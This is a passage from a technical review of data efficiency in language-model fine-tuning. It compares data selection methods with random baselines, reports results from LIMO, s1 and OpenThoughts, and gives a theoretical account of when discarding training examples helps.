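Even if a pretrained model needs only a few kilobytes of extra information to do a task well, a developer still has to find those kilobytes. A six-digit code takes only 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it. They trained every adapter in their experiments, however small, on the full dataset for its task.

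A short program can contain many examples. The mathematics dataset is reported to be about 30 million bits when compressed with SmolLM3. If that covers all 395,000 examples, each takes fewer than 80 bits on average, and 151 kilobytes would hold roughly 16,000 of them. The actual number depends on the model and on which examples the program contains, but a program this small could still hold more examples than LIMA's dataset.

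*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) gives the most extreme case. The researchers froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), using fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the model's layers. This raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. The researchers used GRPO on about 7,500 problems, with four generated solutions per problem and three passes over the data. That required about 90,000 solutions in all, or more than 3,000 for each byte trained.

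The gain is probably less impressive than it sounds. The paper also cites another team's tests, in which the same model scored 88.2% before this training, so much of the improvement may come from fitting the expected answer format. The model was already instruction-tuned, and its developers had trained it on a great deal of data.

SFT did much worse with so few parameters. It reached 83% with 13, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SFT has to absorb every detail of an example's wording, because it has no signal for which details matter. When answers are only right or wrong, a reward carries at most one bit per rollout, but that bit is about what the developer wants. On this account, a model stores more information from a few examples it imitates than from many rewarded rollouts.

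How many examples a behaviour needs probably depends on how often the pretrained model already produces it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate behaviours that a model produces readily, those that turn up only in many attempts, and those it can't practically reach by sampling. They place much style and format training in the first group. For the second, they use the same ideal solution from which DPO starts, and compare two responses:

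$$\log \frac{q(y_a)}{q(y_b)} = \log \frac{p_0(y_a)}{p_0(y_b)} + \frac{R(y_a) - R(y_b)}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before training, $q$ is the model after it, and $R$ is the reward. If a good response starts out 100 times less probable than a bad one, its reward must be higher by $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$, for the two to become equally probable. Training can make such a response common without teaching the model a new ability. But the developer first needs examples of it, and a model that produces it once in hundreds of attempts will supply very few.

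The view that small sets are enough remains common. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially. This is compatible with a power law, in which scores rise fastest over the first examples. On the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, 1,000 mathematics examples give about three quarters of the score that 7,500 give. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants from the model.

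A small dataset can also teach a model a rule that works only for the kind of example it contains. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, it tended to get the answers backwards, taking the human messages for the AI's. The 2,000 examples were enough to change the model's behaviour, but they included no chats.

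## Does a selected subset beat a random one?

Much of the evidence for small datasets comes from comparing a model trained on a selected subset with one trained on the whole pool. The two models differ in which examples they see, how many they see, and usually how long they train, so the first might do better only because the second trained for too long. The right control is a model trained in the same way on a random subset of the same size, because then only the choice of examples differs. If that model does as well as the one trained on the selected subset, the selection contributed nothing.

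Selected subsets beat random ones of the same size in *InstructDiff* (2026), AlpaGasus and BeeS. *InstructDiff* selected 10,000 of 100,000 mathematics examples, and a model trained on them averaged 29.80, against 27.94 for 10,000 random examples and 27.16 for the full pool. Of the 2.64-point gain over the full pool, 0.78 points came from training on less data and 1.86 from the choice of examples. All three started from fairly small pools, though, and developers often start from millions of examples.

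A single random subset is a poor control because results vary from one random subset to another. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from one pool and trained Llama-3-8B on each. The average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, so a selection method could appear to gain two points only because it was compared with a low-scoring random set.

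### Selecting examples that resemble the test

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind. They took the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open chat model, and restored everything its developers had left out. This gave a pool of 5.8 million examples, from which they also drew a pool of 200,000. They compared nine selection methods on seven tests: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval, AlpacaEval, TydiQA (questions in many languages) and SQuAD (reading comprehension).

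Two of the nine methods were random. One sampled evenly across the whole pool, and the other, balanced random selection, took equal numbers from each source until a source ran out. Two more selected examples by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. LESS selected examples whose gradients would improve the model's performance on the target task. Two methods used off-the-shelf embedding models to find examples similar to the task.

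The method that did best, RDS+, also looks for similar examples, but compares them using the internal states of a language model. It turns each example into a vector by averaging the model's last-layer states $h_i$ over the example's $L$ tokens:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

For a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their states reflect more of it. RDS+ then compares the resulting vectors with those of sample queries from the target task, which number between eight (for GSM8K) and 500 (for SQuAD). It cycles through the queries, adding the most similar unchosen example for each, until the subset is full.

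Ivison and colleagues first chose 10,000 examples for each test separately and trained a Llama 2 7B model on each set. These are the averages over the seven tests:

| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| Embedding model (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Plain random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
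| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 4.2 points with the small pool and 9.4 with the large one. A larger pool contains more close matches for RDS+ to select. It also contains more very unusual examples, which may be why selecting the examples with the highest perplexity worked badly with the small pool and even worse with the large one. Ivison and colleagues didn't test LESS on the large pool because it would have required computing gradients for all 5.8 million examples three times.

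Nearly two thirds of the 9.4-point lead came from AlpacaEval (53.5 against 29.0) and GSM8K (33.9 against 16.5). The lead on MMLU was only 2.2 points.

RDS+ also had an advantage over AlpaGasus and LIMA because it used sample questions from each test to build a separate training set for that test. Its success shows that training on examples similar to the test helps, which is a weaker claim than saying some examples are better for training a general assistant.

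### One dataset for all seven tests

Ivison and colleagues next ran an experiment closer to what a developer needs. They selected a single set of 326,000 examples from the large pool, the size of Tülu 2's own training mix, and tested one model on every task. The model trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the Tülu 2 mix, 47.5 for balanced random selection and 44.5 for plain random selection. A model trained on the whole pool scored within 0.1 points of the RDS+ model, which used only about 6% of the pool. When RDS+ selected more than a million examples, the resulting model beat the one trained on the whole pool.

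Balanced random selection, which needs no model or scores, accounted for 3.0 of the 6.4 points by which RDS+ beat plain random selection. Much of the benefit of selection therefore came from correcting the imbalance in the pool, where 94% of the examples came from two collections, FLAN and Open Orca.

RDS+ can also work without sample questions from the tests. It averaged 50.4 with queries from Arena-Hard, which suggests that a good set of queries helps on unseen tasks too. It averaged 47.8 with queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, hardly better than balanced random selection.

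The Arena-Hard result did not hold in a second pool. Ivison and colleagues restored the datasets behind Tülu 3, Tülu 2's successor, selected 939,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ with queries from the tests averaged 76.1, against 74.7 for balanced random selection and 74.6 for plain random selection, a smaller lead than in the first pool. With Arena-Hard queries, it averaged only 67.3 because its scores on TydiQA and SQuAD fell sharply. They ran each non-random method only once, so the 1.4-point lead over balanced random selection could partly be due to chance.

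### How the choice of test decides the winner

IFD (instruction-following difficulty) had one of the worst averages in these experiments and one of the best scores on AlpacaEval. The method measures how much a prompt $Q$ helps a model predict the answer $A$:

$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{\text{loss on } A \text{ given } Q}{\text{loss on } A \text{ alone}}$$

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 when the model sees the prompt, the IFD score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the prompt barely helped. IFD treats such examples as difficult and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

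These are the results for 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool:

| Method | AlpacaEval | MMLU | SQuAD | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 57.4 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Tülu 2's own mix | 54.4 | 50.0 | 86.9 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 50.2 | 89.0 | 50.9 |
| Balanced random | 43.2 | 51.5 | 87.9 | 47.5 |

IFD beats random selection by 14 points on AlpacaEval but loses to it by almost 12 on the average of all seven tests. IFD strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and training on text from OpenAI's models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores. SQuAD measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer given in a friendly paragraph scores badly. The SQuAD score of 17.0 therefore probably exaggerates how much reading ability the model lost, but format is less likely to explain the drop on MMLU.

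In experiments by Xia and colleagues, the examples IFD selected from one pool gave Qwen2-7B its best programming score, 68.5, but its worst MMLU score, 56.7. Every random set gave an MMLU score of about 68.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found the same problem with other methods. Random selection came last on MMLU for all of their datasets, but it was competitive when they averaged over a wider set of benchmarks. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions, but win rates on AlpacaEval were only weakly related to accuracy on IFEval, which checks precise instructions. The relation became almost negative with larger subsets.

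### Random selection from a million examples

Xia and colleagues' subtitle is "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". They tested six methods that need no stronger model to score the data: LESS, IFD, a method based on a model's own quality ratings, one that keeps the examples a model predicts worst, and two that aim for variety. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples from 16 sources, and the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples. These are averages over programming, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following:

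| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random sets, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Worst of the six methods | 54.0 | 53.8 | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| Best of the six methods | 59.6 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Long examples from each cluster | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

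The best of the six methods in each column scored at most one point above the best random set, and in one column it scored below it. Even this comparison overstates the methods' advantage, because a developer would not know in advance which of the six would do best. The worst method scored well below the worst random set in every column.

Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their statistical test is weak because it pools scores from very different benchmarks. On Qwen, most sets scored around 80 in mathematics but below 45 on IFEval, and differences that large would hide a real gain of two points. The score ranges of the five random sets are better evidence.

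Variety seems to explain part of the result. Xia and colleagues grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters and had each quality-based method pick the best examples from every cluster. For the method that selects poorly predicted examples, this raised Llama's average from 47.6 to 52.5 and Qwen's from 54.0 to 57.2. The other three methods gained much less, and some results got slightly worse. Clustering mostly corrected a selection that had become too narrow, making it perform roughly as well as a random set, which keeps the pool's variety by default.

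Selecting long examples from each cluster was the only approach that clearly beat random selection on both pools with Llama. With Qwen, it made no difference on OpenHermes and slightly lowered the average on WildChat. The gains came on tests that a program can check, whereas the wins that Zhao and colleagues reported for long responses were judged by an AI.

Diddee and Ippolito used smaller pools, of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, and the original LLaMA-7B. Across more than 60 combinations of dataset, method and subset size, no method consistently beat random selection overall. DEITA, which scores quality and complexity and skips examples too similar to those already chosen, did consistently beat it on AlpacaEval, but its lead shrank as the subsets grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. The rankings were also unstable. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, an IFD-based method looked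 best with 5,000 examples but was the worst with 10,000.

One of their controls supports selection. They drew random sets only from the examples that none of the methods had picked, and models trained on these sets mostly did worse than all the others. So the methods do tend to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample usually contains enough of them.

### Why the pool matters

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested methods that select data using sample queries from each target task, the kind of selection at which RDS+ had succeeded. They selected subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples from pools of about 200,000. Selection usually beat random sampling when the subsets were small, but the advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and on some tasks random subsets matched or beat several popular methods. Models trained on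 RDS+ subsets sometimes had a higher loss on the sample queries than models trained on random subsets.

The experiments also included the model without any fine-tuning, a control that many papers omit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-4B did better without fine-tuning than with any of the training sets. When that happens, a selected subset can beat a random one and still make the model worse.

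Nayak and colleagues prove a limit on how much selection can gain. Let $L_{\text{rand}}$ be the test loss after training on $B$ random examples and $L_{\text{sel}}$ the loss after training on the $B$ examples closest to the queries. Apart from a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{rand}} - L_{\text{sel}} \;\le\; C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W(\text{pool}, \text{queries}) + W(\text{selected}, \text{queries})$$

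with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent the examples, $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two examples in the pool, and $C_d$ depends only on $d$. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance someone would have to move the examples in one set to turn it into the other.

The first two terms shrink as $B$ grows, which fits the finding that random selection catches up. But the first shrinks very slowly because the vectors in the experiments had 8,192 dimensions. Going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces $B^{-1/d}$ by less than 0.04%. The theorem can explain the experiments only if the examples vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible. It also assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

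The third term is more informative because it does not depend on $B$. If the pool already resembles the target, a random sample does too, and selection helps little. In line with this, *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that its selection method beat random selection on test loss, but only slightly when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. The Tülu 2 pool was a poor match for chat and school mathematics, the two tests where RDS+ gained most. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a 200,000-example sample of Dolci Instruct, the newer and broader dataset behind the Olmo 3 chat models, the ranking of the methods changed and no selection rule won consistently.

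### Good data leaves less to discard

The quality of the pool also affects how a selected subset compares with the whole pool. *RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector that chooses examples again at every training step. A small neural network scores each example from its difficulty, its meaning, how often it has already been used, and how far training has progressed. The selector takes the highest-scoring examples from each of several clusters. The scoring network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each improvement on validation questions from the target tests.

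The first two columns below use a cleaned-up version of Alpaca, and the last two use Tülu 3, a higher-quality dataset:

| Training data | 1% of Alpaca, Llama-3.2-3B | 1% of Alpaca, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1% of Tülu 3, Llama-3.1-8B | 5% of Tülu 3, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.67 | 62.16 | 57.12 | 57.12 |
| Random | 54.20 | 63.94 | 58.30 | 59.87 |
| LESS | – | – | 59.23 | 62.04 |
| RAISE | 55.47 | 64.77 | 59.69 | 62.76 |
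| Full dataset | 54.32 | 63.70 | 61.48 | 61.48 |

On Alpaca, a random 1% did about as well as the full dataset, so most of the apparent "less is more" effect did not depend on selection. Selecting the 1% with RAISE added about another point. On Tülu 3, none of the six ways of choosing 1% of the data matched the full set. With 5%, only RAISE and LESS beat the full set.

Unlike the Alpaca averages, the Tülu 3 averages include GSM8K, which accounts for about 85% of RAISE's shortfall at 1% of the data. On the other three tests, all multiple-choice, 1% was nearly enough. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that models keep improving at mathematics as they train on more examples. GSM8K also accounted for most of RAISE's lead at 5%, because the validation questions helped the selector find reasoning examples.

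Other results suggest the same. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports its best results from keeping 50% of one dataset and 80% of another, both richer than Alpaca. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the full set on LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B is older and weaker than the models Lv and colleagues used, and may have had more to learn from Alpaca.

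### What selection costs

A selection method has to examine the whole pool, however few examples it keeps. Ivison and colleagues estimate the computation for a model with $N$ parameters, a pool of $P$ examples and a selected set of $D$, at 2,048 tokens per example:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2048 \times 2NP}_{\text{RDS+ selection}} \;+\; \underbrace{2 \times 2048 \times 6ND}_{\text{two passes of training}}$$

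Random selection requires only the training compute in the second term. The first term, which covers non-random selection, equals the compute for training on $P/3$ examples, or about 1.9 million for the larger pool. A developer who wants 10,000 examples would therefore use nearly 200 times as much compute to choose them as to train on them. For 326,000 examples, selection and training together take as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random examples, or 39% of the compute for training on the whole pool.

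Ivison and colleagues found that selecting data with RDS+ was worth the extra computation only from about 326,000 selected examples. Below that, using the same computation to train on more random data gave a better model. The formula for the computation RDS+ needs seems to count two passes over the pool where one should be enough, so the true amount may be about half. Selecting with a smaller model also takes less computation. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose the data, the average score over eight trained models was 61.9, compared with 63.0 when Llama 2 7B chose it.

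Diddee and Ippolito priced three other methods in dollars, against the cost of training on everything:

| Dataset | ChatGPT ratings, as in AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD-based method | Training on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| FLAN sample, 88,000 | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct, about 200,000 | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

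The IFD-based method cost more than full training on all four datasets, and DEITA cost more on three. The amounts are small, but they undercut the usual argument that selection saves money. Lv and colleagues estimate that RAISE costs 1.9 times as much as training on the full dataset. Preparing the examples accounts for 0.4 of that, and thirty practice runs, each on 5% of the data, account for the other 1.5.

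Some methods become impractical with a million examples. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight processors to run one of the variety-based methods, and they gave up on another because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 processors.

These comparisons don't account for the fact that a developer can select data once and then train many models on it. If a laboratory trains twenty versions of a model while adjusting other settings, even an expensive selection may be worthwhile.

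### How much data open recipes use

Recent open models have mostly used far more data than LIMA. Tülu 3's SFT mix has 939,344 examples, about a fifth of the 4,783,043 that Ivison and colleagues count in the original datasets. OpenMathInstruct 2 went from 2.57 million examples to 50,000 and FLAN from 961,000 to 90,000, which together account for 88% of the examples removed. Tülu 3's developers kept many smaller sources whole. Their approach is closer to balanced random selection than to LIMA's.

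The successor to that mix, the published SFT dataset for Olmo 3's chat models, is larger still. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that it has 2,152,112 examples, or 1,944,341 after removing those with missing or malformed messages, and that the preference dataset has 259,922 pairs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, gives a similar SFT total but only 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT examples include about 302,000 from WildChat, 228,000 on using tools and 186,000 on Python programming. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes gathering prompts for the reasoning version of the model from other open projects, filtering them heavily and generating new reasoning for the answers.

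Two recipes from 2026 also rely on broad collections. *Rufus-Air* combines public SFT datasets, many of them unchanged, with no new human annotation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* covers mathematics, programming, science, tool use, conversation, safety and more in a single SFT stage. It reports the best results after about one and a half passes over the data, whereas LIMA made 15 passes over its 1,000 examples.

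These numbers reflect what developers chose, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. On Ivison and colleagues' seven tests, a model trained on 939,000 random examples from the Tülu 3 pool averaged 74.7, while one trained on the official mix averaged 73.3. So the developers' chosen proportions did not help on those tests, and a smaller set might have done as well. But the official mix also contains about 111,000 examples on safety and on requests that a model should decline, which none of the seven tests measures. A general assistant needs many such skills, so a dataset that covers them all can reach a million examples even if each skill needs only a few thousand.

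Developers also have little reason to find out which examples they could drop. Training a 7B model on 2.5 million examples took Ivison and colleagues 62 hours on one machine with eight processors. Testing whether half of the examples were unnecessary would take at least one more training run.

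## When a small set beats the whole pool

Early in 2025, two research teams each fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Each reported results at least as good as those from a dataset 59 or more times as large. This was surprising because mathematics scores had kept rising with more fine-tuning examples.

### How LIMO and s1 chose their examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, extended the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning. They argue that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to reason at length. To find those demonstrations, they started with tens of millions of problems:

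1. A small mathematics model made up to four attempts at each problem, and the team dropped every problem it solved.
2. A stronger reasoning model attempted each remaining problem 32 times. The team kept the problems it solved only one to three times, which left 2,125.
3. Three reasoning models wrote several solutions to each problem, and a formula scored them. Length counted for 30% of the score, checking words such as "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%.
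4. The team took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 that scored highest.

The formula gives higher scores to a style of writing in which the solver works slowly, doubts itself and checks its work. That fits the hypothesis, but finding the small dataset took a lot of computation. In the second step alone, a 32-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at every problem left after the first.

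The s1 model was trained on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality together. Choosing at random, or only for variety or length, lowered scores on the 2024 AIME competition by about 30% on average.

Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that already solved about 79% of MATH500. To see how much this existing ability mattered, Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design, with weaker mathematics in its pretraining, on the 817 examples in LIMO's first version. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the newer one scored 57.1%. On MATH500 the scores were 60.4% and 94.8%.

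The difficulty of the problems mattered too. Training on 500 problems from past AIME exams gave a score of 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on easier problems. Some of that gain may come from practising on earlier versions of the same exam.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, compiled these AIME 2024 scores from the LIMO and s1 papers:

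| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts-114k) | 50.2% |
| 59,000 (the s1 pool) | 53.3% |
| 1,000 chosen from the 59,000 | 56.7% |

The model trained on LIMO's revised set of 800 examples scored 63.3%. The model trained on the first version also scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). Students took that exam around the time of LIMO's release, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the model's ability.

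### One question and one weak baseline

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The model trained on the 1,000 selected examples answered 17 correctly (56.7%), and the one trained on all 59,000 answered 16 (53.3%), a difference of one question. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* claims only that the full pool brought no substantial gain over the selection. The result is still striking, but it shows only that the small set matched the full pool.

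The 50.2% for OpenThoughts-114k has a different problem. Ye and colleagues got it by training their own model on the dataset. The dataset's developers had fine-tuned the same base model on it and reported 66.0%. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, later tested the public models under the same conditions, with eight attempts at each question:

| Training set | Examples | Published score | Score in the re-test |
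|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 35.8% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 66.0% | 64.2% |

In the re-test, the model trained on the most data did best. LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts therefore seems to have come from a poor training run on the larger dataset, perhaps with settings that suited a small one. The s1 model's large drop may have several causes. Sun and colleagues note that some published scores come from a single run, and the s1 developers also used a technique that makes the model reason longer before answering.

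The two s1 rows use the same 1,000 questions, but the solutions came from Google's Gemini for s1 and DeepSeek's R1 for s1.1. Switching from Gemini's solutions to R1's added 20 points in the re-test, far more than the gap between any two sets of about 1,000 questions with R1-style solutions.

### What more examples added

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 questions by how well six models did on them. Four were easy, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on growing samples from OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems with solutions by R1, after removing solutions with wrong answers. The last two rows are public models trained from the same base:

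| Training examples | Medium | Hard | All 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% |

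LIMO's argument holds up very well on the medium questions. Training on a thousand examples raised the model's score from 14% to 93%, and it hardly mattered whether the examples covered algebra, geometry or number theory. But the solutions had to be long and in R1's style. The model scored below 90% with short solutions or with Gemini's.

On the hard questions, the score kept rising well beyond 1,000 examples. Sun and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of a problem's steps. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in 35% of attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in 74%. They broke one hard geometry problem into four parts, on which the LIMO model succeeded 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 19% on the whole problem, which the model solved in one attempt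 out of eight.

Results from repeated attempts also fit this account. The LIMO model solved about 87% of the 30 questions at least once in eight tries, close to R1's 90%, but its average was 53.8%, compared with 78.8% for R1. Small-scale fine-tuning seems to have given the model an approach that could work on most questions, but the model didn't solve them reliably.

The hard score falls from 52.1% at 10,000 examples to 47.9% at 114,000. With eight attempts at each of twelve questions, that is a difference of four answers out of 96, so it may be chance. The sets of up to 20,000 examples all come from one mathematics collection, while OpenThoughts-114k includes about 25,000 questions on coding, science and puzzles, and the million-example set draws on still more sources. Within the single source, the score stayed between 48% and 52% from 5,000 examples onwards. The rise to 64.6% could therefore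 come from the new sources as well as from the larger number of examples.

Sun and colleagues made five passes over every set, so the model received about 1,560 updates with 10,000 examples and about 156 with 1,000. Training longer on the smaller set might have produced some of the same gain.

They also compared selecting examples carefully with adding more. From the same collection, they picked the roughly 1,000 examples most similar to the hard test questions. These gave 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for a random 1,000. Doubling the random set to 2,000 helped more, adding 7 points according to their text and 10 according to their table. The selection also had an unfair advantage because it used the test questions. Over all 30 questions, a random 1,000 examples (55.7%) did about as well as LIMO (53.8%) and s1.1 (56.3%).

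That agrees with the evidence that a random sample is hard to beat, but it conflicts with the s1 finding that random selection did much worse. The difference may come from the pools, since every example in the filtered OpenR1-Math pool already had a correct solution in the style the base model needed to learn.

None of the training sets helped with the four extremely hard questions, on which every model in the series scored about zero. R1 solved them in only 9.4% of attempts, so imitating its solutions may have been of little use.

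### One pipeline at many sizes

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dataset but kept its source the same. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose each step of a process for making reasoning data, then trained on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples from that process. Average scores on mathematics, coding and science rose strongly with size. They made 13 passes over the smallest sets and five over the largest, which partly addresses the concern about training length.

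The finished dataset has 1.2 million examples. Training on it raised the 7B model's average over twelve benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3, and Guha and colleagues report that their data also outperformed the LIMO and s1.1 sets. Size was not the only reason for the gain, since their previous dataset already had about a million examples. A model trained on that dataset scored 38.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on the new one.

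Keeping the questions that a language model rated as hardest, or answered at greatest length, beat random selection by 4 to 6 points in mathematics and coding. For coding, drawing questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 when the same number of examples came from sixteen sources. This is evidence against adding sources for variety, at least when they bring in weaker questions.

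Filtering the answers, on the other hand, didn't help. For the mathematics data, they generated 63,200 answers and compared ways of halving them:

| Answers kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 |
| A random half | 41.6 |
| The shortest answers | 41.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 |

The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5, so checking the answers probably made the data slightly worse. This may be because a long wrong solution to a hard problem still contains many sound steps, and checking removes more of the hardest problems than of the easier ones.

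Guha and colleagues also compared using more questions with using more answers per question. In science, training on 31,600 examples with one answer per question gave an average score of 35.0, and training on the same number with sixteen answers per question gave 36.2. The second set has only 1,975 questions, about twice s1's 1,000. They used sixteen answers per question for the final dataset, so its 1.2 million examples come from roughly 75,000 questions.

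These results support LIMO's use of a few hard questions more than its use of one answer to each. The experiments used a 7B model, though, and a larger one might learn more from a single answer.

### A theory of when discarding data helps

Dohmatob and colleagues study a much simpler learning problem, in which they can calculate exactly when a subset beats the whole. Each example is a point $x$ with $d$ random coordinates and a label of +1 or −1. A flat boundary separates the two labels, and a vector at right angles to the boundary describes it. The theory has three such vectors:

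- $w_*$ gives the true labels, $y = \text{sign}(x^\top w_*)$.
- $w_g$ belongs to the generator, which labels the training data and may get some labels wrong.
- $w_o$ belongs to the selector, which decides what to keep and has its own idea of where the boundary runs.

The quality of the generator is $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between $w_g$ and $w_*$, and the quality of the selector is $\rho_*$, the cosine of the angle between $w_o$ and $w_*$. A perfect generator has $\rho = 1$. In general its error rate is

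$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \rho$$

which is just the angle as a share of 180 degrees. A generator whose boundary is 18 degrees off mislabels 10% of the examples.

The selector measures an example's difficulty by its distance from the selector's boundary, $|x^\top w_o|$. "Keep easy" retains the examples farther away than some threshold, and "keep hard" retains the closer ones. A stricter version, modelled on LIMO and s1, also drops every example whose label differs from the selector's.

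The learner then fits a vector $\hat w$ to the examples that remain:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{2}\,(x_i^\top w - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the size of the pool, $p_i$ is 1 for a kept example and 0 for a discarded one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Dohmatob and colleagues derive a formula for the error of $\hat w$ on new points when $n$ and $d$ are both very large. In 15 simulated settings, the formula was off by 1.8% on average.

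Their main theorem assumes a very large pool and a nearly perfect selector, and compares rules that keep the same fraction of the pool. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, while keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the generator makes mistakes.

A slightly wrong boundary mostly mislabels points close to the true boundary, just as noise does the most damage to close preference pairs. These points are the most informative when labeled correctly, but they mislead the learner when their labels are often wrong. Distant points are less informative because many possible boundaries would give them the same label.

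Working through the formulas for a generator that mislabels 10% of the examples, a perfect selector and unlimited data gives these figures:

| Examples kept | Wrong labels among them | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
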